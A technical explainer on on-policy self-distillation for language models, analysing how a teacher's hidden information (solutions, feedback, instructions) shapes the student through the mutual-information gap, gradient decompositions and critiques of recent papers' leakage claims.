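# How much of a teacher's hidden information reaches the student in distillation

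## How a teacher with hidden information trains a student

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. In the versions that spread through language-model research in early 2026, the teacher need not be larger than the student. It can be a copy of the student whose prompt also contains a worked solution, an answer, an error message or an instruction that the student never sees. Most papers call this extra material privileged information, but this report calls it hidden information, or $r$. The student trains only on the teacher's predictions, but those predictions depend on $r$, so some of $r$ may pass into the student.

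### What the student has to match

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

At each position in a text, a model outputs a next-token distribution. For Qwen3, the family of open models used in many of these experiments, this distribution has 151,936 entries, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field (Robert and Qader, 2026). Distillation can use all of these entries, while ordinary training on a fixed text uses only the one for the token that came next.

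The usual measure of how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is zero when they are identical, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters in practice. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises a student that gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL puts the student first and penalises a student that gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

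Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.49 to each of two tokens and 0.02 to a third. One student gives 0.98 to one of the two likely tokens and 0.01 to each of the others, while a second student gives all three equal probability. Forward KL is 2.28 bits for the first student and 0.46 for the second, so minimizing it strongly favours the second. Reverse KL is 0.91 bits for the first and 0.98 for the second, so minimizing it slightly favours the first.

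The comparison also needs a text, which either the teacher or the student can write. Older distillation used fixed examples, often written by the teacher. A student trained that way gets no practice at continuing its own sentences, mistakes included, as it must when in use. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) likens fixed-text training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy training, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token, which is more like having each of your own moves graded. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, before it was used with teachers that have hidden information. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have since adopted it, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*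 (2026) notes.

### One step of on-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) keeps the student's own text but replaces the larger teacher with a copy of the same model that has $r$ in its prompt. Take the question "What is 17 × 6?", with the worked solution "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102" as $r$. (The probabilities here are illustrative, and each number counts as one token.)

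The student receives only the question and writes "17 × 6 = 60 + 36 = 96". The teacher's prompt contains the question, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's answer. The teacher processes the student's text in one pass, without writing any text itself, and produces a next-token distribution at every position based on the solution and the student's words up to that point.

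After "60 +", the student gave 0.5 to "42", 0.4 to "36" and 0.1 to everything else, and it happened to sample "36". The teacher gives 0.95 to "42", 0.01 to "36" and 0.04 to the rest. If we treat the rest as a single token, the forward KL at this position is about 0.77 bits. Robert and Qader show that the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is proportional to $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, the student's probability minus the teacher's. This difference is −0.45 for "42", so training raises its logit, and +0.39 for "36", so training lowers it. Every other token in the vocabulary also gets a small adjustment. At the next position, the teacher predicts what follows "60 + 36 =" with both the student's mistake and the correct solution in its input. The student is trained to match that prediction too.

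Averaged over positions and training examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|\hat y|} \sum_{t} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $\hat y$ the student's answer, $\hat y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$, and $\theta$ the student's parameters. The gradient flows only through $p_S$. If it also flowed through the teacher, training could close the distance by making the teacher ignore $r$.

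This algorithm comes from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which kept the teacher fixed at the starting model because that made training more stable. It also capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the loss, because a few stylistic tokens otherwise outweighed the mathematical ones. The paper tested both directions of KL on Qwen3-1.7B. On a 2025 mathematics contest, forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, and reverse KL raised it to only 37.5%. This does little to settle which direction is better, since the test covered one small model and thirty questions, and other groups have done well with reverse KL.

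The appeal of OPSD is mostly that it needs fewer generated tokens. Reinforcement learning on this kind of problem typically samples several long answers and gives each a single reward for being right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues needed one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while their reinforcement-learning baseline used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. On the 1.7B model, OPSD raised average accuracy over three contests from 37.1% to 42.5% in 100 steps, while the baseline peaked at 37.7%. On the 8B model, the two methods scored about the same. But fewer tokens do not mean less computation. Robert and Qader cite timings in which an OPSD step takes nearly twice as long as a reinforcement-learning step at an equal budget.

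### What the teacher sees

The simplest hidden information a teacher can have is a final answer with no working. OPSD normally gives the teacher the full worked solution. Three other methods, all from January and February 2026, use other kinds of hidden information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses feedback on the student's own attempt. In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in the prompt, the same model re-evaluates the code it already wrote and assigns a lower probability to the few tokens that caused the error. The feedback can also be a runtime error or a successful attempt at the same question.

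*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to learn from stronger models whose developers hide the reasoning and show only the actions, such as calls to a booking system. Its method, π-Distill, puts the stronger model's tool calls, or hints summarising them, in the teacher's prompt. In π-Distill the teacher writes the text, and teacher and student share one set of weights that trains in both roles at once. The paper also describes its own method called OPSD, which adds a reward for success and uses reverse KL as a penalty, so the name OPSD covers two different objectives.

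*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents on-policy context distillation (OPCD), in which the teacher's hidden information consists of instructions. The teacher's prompt contains either a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation) or a list of lessons a model has drawn from earlier problems.

| Method | Hidden information | Who writes the text | Teacher's weights |
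|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) | Worked solution | Student | Fixed at the starting model |
| SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | Error message, other feedback or a successful attempt | Student | Follow the student slowly, or blend it with the starting model |
| π-Distill (Penaloza and colleagues) | A stronger model's tool calls, or hints based on them | Teacher | Shared with the student |
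| OPCD (Ye and colleagues) | System prompt or lessons from earlier problems | Student | Frozen by default |

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a teacher with extra input predates language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, set out the theory of learning using privileged information, which Vapnik had earlier called learning using hidden information. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, define it as learning from triplets of an input, a label and an additional description that is available during training but not at test time. In one example, the input is a biopsy image, the label indicates whether the tissue is cancerous, and the additional description is a pathologist's written report. The final rule has to work from the image alone because a surgeon cannot wait for a report during an operation.

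Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this with distillation. They train a teacher on the reports, record the probabilities it assigns to each label, and then train a student on the images to match a blend of those probabilities and the true labels. The student never has to reconstruct the report, which would probably be harder than classifying the image. The appeal of the probabilities in this line of work was that they carry more information per example than labels alone.

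*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the drawback with a thought experiment from robotics-style imitation learning. An agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed code, which the agent can learn by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2. The good door among these three changes at random every round. The teacher knows which door it is and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher without this knowledge learns to pick among the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never learns the code.

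Weihs and colleagues prove the general result that a student that imitates perfectly ends up with the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student cannot see. In language models, a student without the hidden information $r$ can likewise do no better than match the average teacher, which is the teacher's next-token distribution averaged over every $r$ that could accompany a question.

### Entropy and mutual information

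Information theory has an exact measure of how much the teacher's choice depends on what it was shown. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a random outcome $Y$:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: $I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Let $R$ be the coin's result and $Y$ the call. Before the call, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about what you will hear, while someone who saw the coin has only 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if your friend never erred and zero if the calls were random. In the game with four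 doors, the teacher's choice is equally likely to be any of three and becomes certain once you know the good door, so the mutual information is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

For language models, the relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;R \mid X)$, called the mutual information gap. It measures how much $r$ adds about the teacher's next token for someone who already has the question $X$ and the text so far. If the coin lay in plain view, being told how it landed would add nothing. In the multiplication problem, the answer 102 follows from the question, so strictly speaking only the solution's route and wording can add anything. But a student that cannot yet multiply is in much the same position as someone who has not seen the coin.

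### Three meanings of "leakage"

Papers on these methods often say that hidden information "leaks", and they use the word for at least three different things.

In one sense, leakage means that the target, which is whatever the student has to match at a given position, depends on $r$. This dependence comes from the teacher and the training data, and it exists before the student starts training. *DemoPSD* (2026) relies on this sense when it attributes the failure it calls "privileged information leakage" to a mutual information gap greater than zero. *CEPO* (2026) uses "information leakage" for the effect of this dependence on the gradient.

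Another is retained information, which is what someone could find out about $r$ by examining the trained student. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher that sees confidential clinical annotations while the student sees only the case descriptions. The student might reveal that a particular patient's record was in the training data without reproducing the annotation.

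Visible leakage is behaviour that gives away the hidden information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer in which an OPSD-trained model, given only a statistics question, writes that "the reference solution says" no and starts checking its work again. The paper counts such remarks as leakage and attributes them to correlations between $x$ and $r$ stored in the parameters, which it attributes to the mutual information gap. This explanation may well be right, but each step needs its own evidence.

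The three do not always occur together. In the game with doors, the target depends on $r$ as strongly as possible, but the student that learns the average retains nothing about where the good door was in any round. Similarly, a model could pick up the habit of mentioning a reference solution without learning what any particular solution contained.

Distillation is sometimes used to transfer the hidden information deliberately. Ye and colleagues want a student that behaves as if the system prompt were still there, which avoids processing the prompt every time. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without a system prompt and 66.4% with one. After distillation, it scored 76.3% without one. Every question in that training run came with the same instructions, so $r$ did not vary and $I(Y;R \mid X)$ was zero. Averaging over $r$ therefore left the teacher unchanged, and in principle the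 student could match it exactly, including the effect of the instructions.

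## The mutual information between the teacher's prediction and what it was shown

Worked solutions vary, unlike the fixed instructions in context distillation, so a student that doesn't see $r$ still has some loss even when it matches the average teacher. Yang and colleagues prove that this remaining loss equals the mutual information gap, and they base their explanation of leakage on this result. The proof is short and correct, but it doesn't support all the conclusions that they and some later papers have drawn from it.

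### The decomposition

Take one question and one position in the student's answer, and leave both out of the notation. Let $p_T(v \mid r)$ be the probability the teacher gives to token $v$ when shown $r$, and let $\bar p_T(v) = \mathbb{E}_r[p_T(v \mid r)]$ be the average teacher. The theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T(\cdot \mid r) \,\|\, p_S)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_T \,\|\, p_S) + I(Y;R \mid X)$$

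The left side is the OPSD loss at this position, with forward KL. On the right, only the student's divergence from the average teacher depends on the student.

The proof starts from the definition of the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T(\cdot \mid r) \,\|\, p_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_v p_T(v \mid r) \log_2 \frac{p_T(v \mid r)}{p_S(v)}\right]$$

Multiplying the fraction by $\bar p_T(v)/\bar p_T(v)$, which is 1, lets us split the logarithm in two:

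$$= \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_v p_T(v \mid r) \Big(\log_2 \frac{p_T(v \mid r)}{\bar p_T(v)} + \log_2 \frac{\bar p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}\Big)\right]$$

The first logarithm contributes the average divergence between the teacher shown a particular $r$ and the average teacher. Writing it as a difference gives $H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$, which is the mutual information. The second logarithm does not contain $r$, so the expectation only turns $p_T(v \mid r)$ into $\bar p_T(v)$:

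$$= I(Y;R \mid X) + \sum_v \bar p_T(v) \log_2 \frac{\bar p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} = I(Y;R \mid X) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the student equals the average teacher, and the remaining loss equals the gap.

This remainder adds a constant to the OPSD loss, which does not move its minimum, so OPSD has the same best student as a loss that uses the average teacher directly. Yang and colleagues call the objective "ill-posed" because of the remainder, which seems too strong. Ordinary language-model training also has a minimum loss above zero, because a text can continue in many ways and no model can predict which one comes next. If the remainder does harm, it must do so in some other way, and Yang and colleagues argue that it acts through the gradients of individual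 examples.

They also state that the gap does not depend on the student's parameters. This is true at a fixed position, where the gap depends only on the teacher and the probabilities of each $r$. It is not quite true of the whole loss, because the student writes the text. If training leads the student to write answers in which the solution makes less difference to the teacher's next-token prediction, the gap averaged over positions falls.

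Other groups have proved the same identity. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) extends it to students too limited to represent the average teacher. The best such student is still the one closest to the average teacher. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) derives a version for robots, where the teacher is also shown what happened after the moment of action. The student works from a compressed summary of the camera images, so the loss has a third term for what the summary leaves out.

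### A worked example

Suppose a question has two equally likely reference solutions, one algebraic and one geometric, and the next token is either A or B. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 when shown the algebraic solution and 0.1 when shown the geometric one. Averaged over the two solutions, the teacher's probability for A is 0.5.

The average teacher's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and the prediction of a teacher shown either solution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The gap is therefore 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats with the natural logarithms most papers use. This is the same number as for the friend who miscalls a coin one time in ten, because the teacher's token indicates which solution the teacher saw, also with a one-in-ten chance of error.

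| Student's probability for A | Loss with algebraic solution | Loss with geometric solution | Average loss | Divergence from average teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 1.146 | 0.657 | 0.126 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.536 | 1.268 | 0.737 |

In each row, the average loss is 0.531 bits plus the divergence from the average teacher. A student that copies the algebraic teacher exactly has a loss of 2.536 bits whenever the teacher was shown the geometric solution, so its average loss is higher than that of a student that matches the average teacher.

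Hedging makes the student less certain than its teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the entropy of the average teacher is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual teachers. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the student's entropy reached 0.70 under OPSD, compared with 0.49 under a variant that trains almost only on answers the student got right. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two methods also differ in what the teacher sees.

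### Which losses the theorem covers

The theorem holds for forward KL over the full vocabulary. With reverse KL, the best student matches the teachers' geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example this is also 0.5, by symmetry, but the minimum loss is 0.737 bits instead of 0.531. If the teacher gave A a probability of 0.5 when shown the geometric solution, forward KL would lead the student to 0.7 and reverse KL to 0.75. Reverse KL also has a minimum loss above zero whenever the teachers differ, but this minimum is not the mutual information. *DemoPSD* nevertheless applies the mutual-information gap to SDPO, whose loss it writes as a reverse KL. The student still cannot fully match the teacher in that case, but the formula for the remaining loss no longer holds.

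Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary entry's share of the loss, which is a bigger problem in practice. Hossain and colleagues point out that the theorem does not describe the capped loss exactly. They found that the usual cap of 0.05 affects about 30% of tokens and removes 94% to 97% of the positive part of the KL divergence, so most of the loss in the theorem never reaches the optimizer.

### The contribution of a single token

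The gap is an average, and each token's contribution to it has a simple form:

$$\log_2 p(y \mid x, r) - \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this log-ratio as the pointwise mutual information between the token and $r$. It is positive if seeing $r$ makes the token more likely and negative if less likely.

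In the example, suppose the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 when it has no solution. With the algebraic solution, A scores $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.848$ bits and B scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.322$ bits. The teacher would write A nine times in ten, so the average score on its own tokens would be 0.531 bits, which is the gap. In on-policy training, however, the student writes the tokens. It picks A and B equally often, so the average score is −0.737 bits, the negative of the reverse KL. The log-ratios recorded on the student's text during training therefore do not average to the mutual information.

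Over a whole answer $y$, the scores add up to

$$\sum_t \big[\log_2 p(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t}) - \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \log_2 \frac{p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)}$$

This total is how much more plausible $r$ becomes once the answer is known. Yang and colleagues derive the same identity and give the example of solving $2x + 3 = 7$, where writing "2x = 4" makes the correct solution more plausible and writing "5x = 7" makes it less plausible. Shen and colleagues measured scores well above zero for "Given" and well below zero for "Wait" and "Maybe".

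Interpreting the log-ratio as mutual information assumes that the model's prediction without $r$ equals the average of its predictions with $r$. This holds for a perfectly consistent reasoner by the laws of probability, but training does not guarantee that it holds for a language model. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it may fail, for instance when $r$ is very long.

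If the assumption held exactly, and the solutions in the training data were distributed as the model expected, the student would equal the average teacher from the start. The entire loss would be the gap, so the student would learn nothing from OPSD. Since OPSD does improve some models, at least one of these conditions probably fails. The measured log-ratio then combines the effect of a particular $r$ with the difference between the average teacher and the student. For instance, if the model without a solution gave A a probability of 0.7, A's score with the algebraic solution would be 0.36 bits, but the gap would still be 0.531 bits.

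### What the average runs over

At a given position, the average teacher should weight each $r$ by its probability given the question and the text so far. In OPSD the text so far makes no difference to these weights. The student writes it from the question alone, so it carries no information about $r$ beyond what the question already provides:

$$P(r \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) = P(r \mid x)$$

In the example, the two solutions therefore stay equally likely no matter how long the answer gets. The log-ratios over an answer can still add up to a large number, because an answer can fit a solution that its writer never saw.

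When the teacher writes the text, as in π-Distill, its words gradually reveal $r$. Suppose it has written A, and the next token again has probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the solution. After A, the algebraic solution has probability 0.9, so the average teacher gives the next token $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The gap at this position is only 0.211 bits, compared with 0.531 if the student had written the text.

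Some on-policy methods are exceptions because their $r$ depends on the student's answer. SDPO's feedback depends on that answer, and Feng and colleagues show the teacher the complete answer, including the part after the position the teacher is scoring. In these cases the text so far carries information about $r$, and the weights have to account for it.

### One reference per question

OPSD training sets usually contain one worked solution per question. If $P(r \mid x)$ is taken from the frequencies in the data, each question has only one possible $r$. The average teacher is then the same as the teacher itself, so the gap is zero and no part of the loss is irreducible.

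Suppose the training set contains two questions of the kind in the example, one paired with an algebraic solution and the other with a geometric one. A student that memorises the pairing can give A a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the other. Its training loss is then zero, which is 0.531 bits below the supposed floor. To do this, the student must store in its parameters which solution went with which question. This is information about $r$, so leakage is one way for the student's loss to fall below the floor.

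Yang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that a question has many valid solutions, and that $r$ is uncertain for a student that can neither see it nor derive it from $x$, even if the data pair each question with only one solution. This is right for questions the student has not seen before, and for a single pass through the data, in which the student is scored on each question before it can memorise the solution.

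Yang and colleagues' own runs may well have used each question at most once. With batches of 256 and a training set of about 123,000 questions, 100 steps would cover roughly a fifth of the data. But that would also count against their explanation of leakage, which is that the student learns a mapping from $x$ to $r$. A student that sees each question once gains nothing on later questions by remembering earlier pairings. It can learn regularities that hold across questions, such as the kind of solution common in the dataset, but these are already part of $P(r \mid x)$ and do not lower the floor. With repeated passes, memorising pairings does help, and the floor no longer limits the training loss.

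A student can also get below the floor legitimately by working out $r$ itself. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their reference solutions are tied to the problems, so a capable enough student could infer something about the solutions from the problems alone. To see how much the solution adds for actual models, they cut off the student's failed attempts partway and had the model continue them with and without the reference solution.

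| Model | Correct without the solution | Correct with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 67% |

The solution made little difference when the original attempt had ended correctly (99% against 95% for the smaller model). What $r$ adds therefore depends on both the student and the attempt. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that the relevant uncertainty is the student's own, but it is a problem for their theorem. If $P(r \mid x)$ describes what the student does not know, it changes as the student learns, so the gap depends on the student's parameters after all.

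### The gap and what the student retains

A large gap does not imply that much of $r$ ends up in the student. Feng and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which the task is to write a string of $T$ identical bits. The student chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits.

The teacher sees the student's whole string and always predicts its last bit. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would repeat that bit every time and always succeed. At each position, its prediction depends entirely on $r$, and the gap is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two tokens. But the student's earlier tosses carry no information about the last one, so the average teacher gives each bit a probability of 0.5. The student already does the same, so exact distillation leaves it unchanged and it retains none of the information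 in $r$.

In context distillation, by contrast, the gap is zero, yet the student can learn the whole effect of the instructions. This is possible because the gap measures only how the teacher's predictions vary with $r$ for a given question. Whatever all the possible values of $r$ have in common is kept in the average teacher, so the student can learn it even though it adds nothing to the gap.

### The flat KL curve

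Yang and colleagues' main evidence that the floor matters in practice comes from comparing two training runs. They tracked the KL divergence between teacher and student on text the student generated. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, with an external teacher that sees only what the student sees, the divergence fell steadily. Under OPSD, it dipped in the first few steps and then levelled off close to where it had started.

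They conclude that the student came close to the average teacher almost at once and that the remaining divergence is the gap. The external teacher has no $r$, so its gap is zero and the divergence can keep falling. This is a reasonable reading, but the runs differ in more than $r$. The external teacher is a separate model, while the OPSD teacher is a copy of the student. In the setup the paper describes, the OPSD teacher takes on the student's current weights every ten steps. Each update can change the gap, and the divergence can stay level while both models change. A cleaner test would use the same frozen teacher with and without $r$.

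A flat curve also does not show how large the gap is. Estimating the gap would require averaging the teacher's predictions over several solutions per question. The divergence between teacher and student may include much more than the gap. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes that if teacher and student start from the same weights, with the same prompt format and reasoning mode, a teacher without a reference gives zero loss at the start. In that case $r$ accounts for all of the initial divergence. But OPSD often gives the two models different formats. Hossain and colleagues found that on Qwen3-1.7B, 55% of the divergence came from the template that switches on the model's thinking mode, 15% from the wording around the reference, and only 30% from the content of the reference. On the 4B model, the content accounted for only 17%. Some of this share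 may be a shift that every solution produces, which the student can learn and which is therefore not part of the gap.

The curve sometimes levels off well below its starting value. *RELAY* (2026) gave a frozen teacher a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer. The divergence fell from 0.55 to 0.18 by step 150 and stayed there until step 200. A fixed floor would produce this shape, but so would a student that had stopped learning for other reasons. The loss compared only the relative probabilities of the teacher's top 64 tokens, and the overlap between the two models' top 64 rose only from 0.40 to 0.44. At step 140, the student scored 40.4 on the task, while the teacher with the rubric scored 90.5.

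Hossain and colleagues found that a student moved away from a frozen teacher. Over 100 steps of OPSD on the 1.7B model, the share of positions where the student and teacher ranked the same token first fell from 93.2% to 88.8%. They consider this consistent with the theorem, since the average teacher is less decisive than the individual teachers. But they also prove that the cap on the loss can reverse the update for a token the teacher favours, which could cause the same drift without any gap.

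## How the hidden information enters the student's parameters

At a fixed position, the mutual information gap only adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't affect the average gradient. But training doesn't follow the average gradient exactly, because each update is computed from a batch of particular questions, each with its own $r$. Yang and colleagues argue that the hidden information enters the student through these updates.

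### The gradient of one example

For one question and one position, the gradient of the forward-KL loss with a particular $r$ is

$$g(r) = -\sum_v p_T(v \mid r)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_S(v)$$

Yang and colleagues add and subtract the average teacher, which splits the gradient in two:

$$g(r) = \underbrace{-\sum_v \bar p_T(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_S(v)}_{\text{pull towards the average teacher}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_v \big[p_T(v \mid r) - \bar p_T(v)\big] \nabla_\theta \log p_S(v)}_{r\text{-specific deviation}}$$

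The pull is the same for every $r$, while the deviation changes with $r$ and averages to zero because $p_T(v \mid r)$ averages to $\bar p_T(v)$.

The split is easier to see in the gradient with respect to the student's logits, which is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Adding and subtracting the average teacher here gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_u} = \big[p_S(u) - \bar p_T(u)\big] + \big[\bar p_T(u) - p_T(u \mid r)\big]$$

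The second bracket is the deviation $\delta_u(r)$, which is the average teacher minus the teacher shown $r$. It has no student term, so for a fixed position and a fixed teacher it stays the same size however much the student has learned.

Backpropagation then turns the logit gradients into changes to the weights. This step uses the student's activations but does not use $r$ again, so the logit gradients already contain all the information about $r$ that an update can carry. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) make the same point about a classifier's labels in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*.

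In the example with two solutions, the algebraic one raises the teacher's probability for A from the average of 0.5 to 0.9, so the deviation is −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B. Training subtracts the gradient, which raises A's logit. With the geometric solution the signs are reversed. The squared length of the deviation is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ either way. In general, its mean squared length is the sum of the variances of the teacher's probabilities:

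$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\|\delta(r)\|^2\big] = \sum_v \mathrm{Var}_r\big[p_T(v \mid r)\big]$$

### How the deviation relates to the mutual information

The gap sets an upper limit on this length. Let $s$ be the total probability that a particular $r$ moves from some tokens to others, compared with the average teacher. Pinsker's inequality states that $2s^2$ is at most the KL divergence between the two distributions, measured in nats. The positive entries of the deviation add up to $s$, and so do the sizes of the negative ones. Non-negative numbers that add up to $s$ have squares that add up to at most $s^2$, so

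$$\|\delta(r)\|^2 \le 2s^2 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid r) \,\|\, \bar p_T\big)$$

Averaging over $r$ turns the right side into the mutual information:

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}_r\big[p_T(v \mid r)\big] \le I(Y;R \mid X)$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.4 and the squared length is 0.32, just below the gap of 0.368 nats.

A small gap therefore guarantees a small deviation, but the deviation can also be small when the gap is large. Suppose a question has five equally likely solutions. The teacher sees one of them and gives half its probability to a token that all five share and the other half to a token specific to that solution. The gap is now 0.80 nats, more than twice as large as before, but the deviation's mean squared length is only 0.20. As the number of solutions increases, the gap grows without limit, but the mean squared length never exceeds 0.25.

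Yang and colleagues describe the variance of the deviation as proportional to the mutual information, and elsewhere as increasing monotonically with it. The inequality implies neither claim, and the example with five solutions contradicts both. *CEPO* repeats the claim of proportionality.

Their formula for the variance in terms of the student's parameters also has a problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\|\delta\|^2\big] = \sum_v \mathrm{Var}_r\big[p_T(v \mid r)\big]\, \|\nabla_\theta \log p_S(v)\|^2$$

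This leaves out the cross terms, which arise because the teacher's probabilities vary together. The paper's appendix acknowledges this and describes the formula as exact for the diagonal terms and a lower bound on the whole, but the formula can exceed the true value. For example, suppose a student is almost certain of a token C, whose probability under the teacher does not depend on $r$, while $r$ moves probability between A and B, whose probabilities each have variance $V$. The derivative of $\log p_S(v)$ with respect to the logit $z_u$ is $1 - p_S(u)$ if $u = v$ and $-p_S(u)$ otherwise. In the order A, B, C, the gradient is therefore $(1, 0, -1)$ for A and $(0, 1, -1)$ for B. Each has squared length 2, so the formula gives $4V$. But A gains exactly the probability that B loses, so their contributions to C cancel. This leaves a multiple of $(1, -1, 0)$, and the true value is $2V$.

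The formula can also give too low a value. In the example with two solutions, with the student at 0.5, it gives 0.16 instead of 0.32. So it is neither exact nor a bound in either direction. The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim that the deviation does not disappear while the teacher's predictions depend on $r$, which is correct.

### Early gains, then decline

Yang and colleagues use the split to explain their training results. Validation accuracy under OPSD peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the number of answers with visible leakage rose throughout the 100 steps. On their account, the student starts far from the average teacher, so the pull toward it dominates and the student improves. As the student gets closer, the pull weakens but the deviation does not, so deviations make up a growing share of the updates. These deviations build up in the parameters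 as correlations between $x$ and $r$.

The first half of this is easy to follow in the example. If the student gives A a probability of 0.95, the pull has a squared length of 0.405, against 0.32 for the deviation. At 0.6 the pull is down to 0.02, and the deviation is still 0.32. Averaging over a batch makes the deviation much smaller, though. With 256 questions and an independent $r$ for each, its mean squared length falls by a factor of 256, to about 0.001. (Averaging over the positions within an answer helps less, because they all share one $r$.)

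However, the algebra doesn't guarantee that this pull helps the student. Feng and colleagues work out that, to a first approximation, moving towards the average teacher helps only if it shifts probability to tokens from which the student is more likely to reach a correct answer when it continues by itself.

That condition can fail even when the deviation is zero. Suppose a student gives "Wait" and "So" a probability of 0.5 each, and succeeds 60% of the time after "Wait" and 40% of the time after "So". A teacher that has been given any solution doesn't need to check its work, so it gives "So" a probability of 0.9 regardless of which solution it was given. The deviation is therefore zero, but a student that matches this teacher at that position goes from a 50% chance of success to 42%.

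Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of this kind in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They attribute the decline in mathematics to teachers expressing less uncertainty when they have a solution. To the extent that every solution has this effect, it is part of the average teacher's behaviour and reaches the student through the pull. The timing in one of their runs also differs from Yang and colleagues' account. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with SDPO and a fixed teacher that saw full solutions, lost accuracy sharply at the start, when the pull should have been strongest, and then partly recovered.

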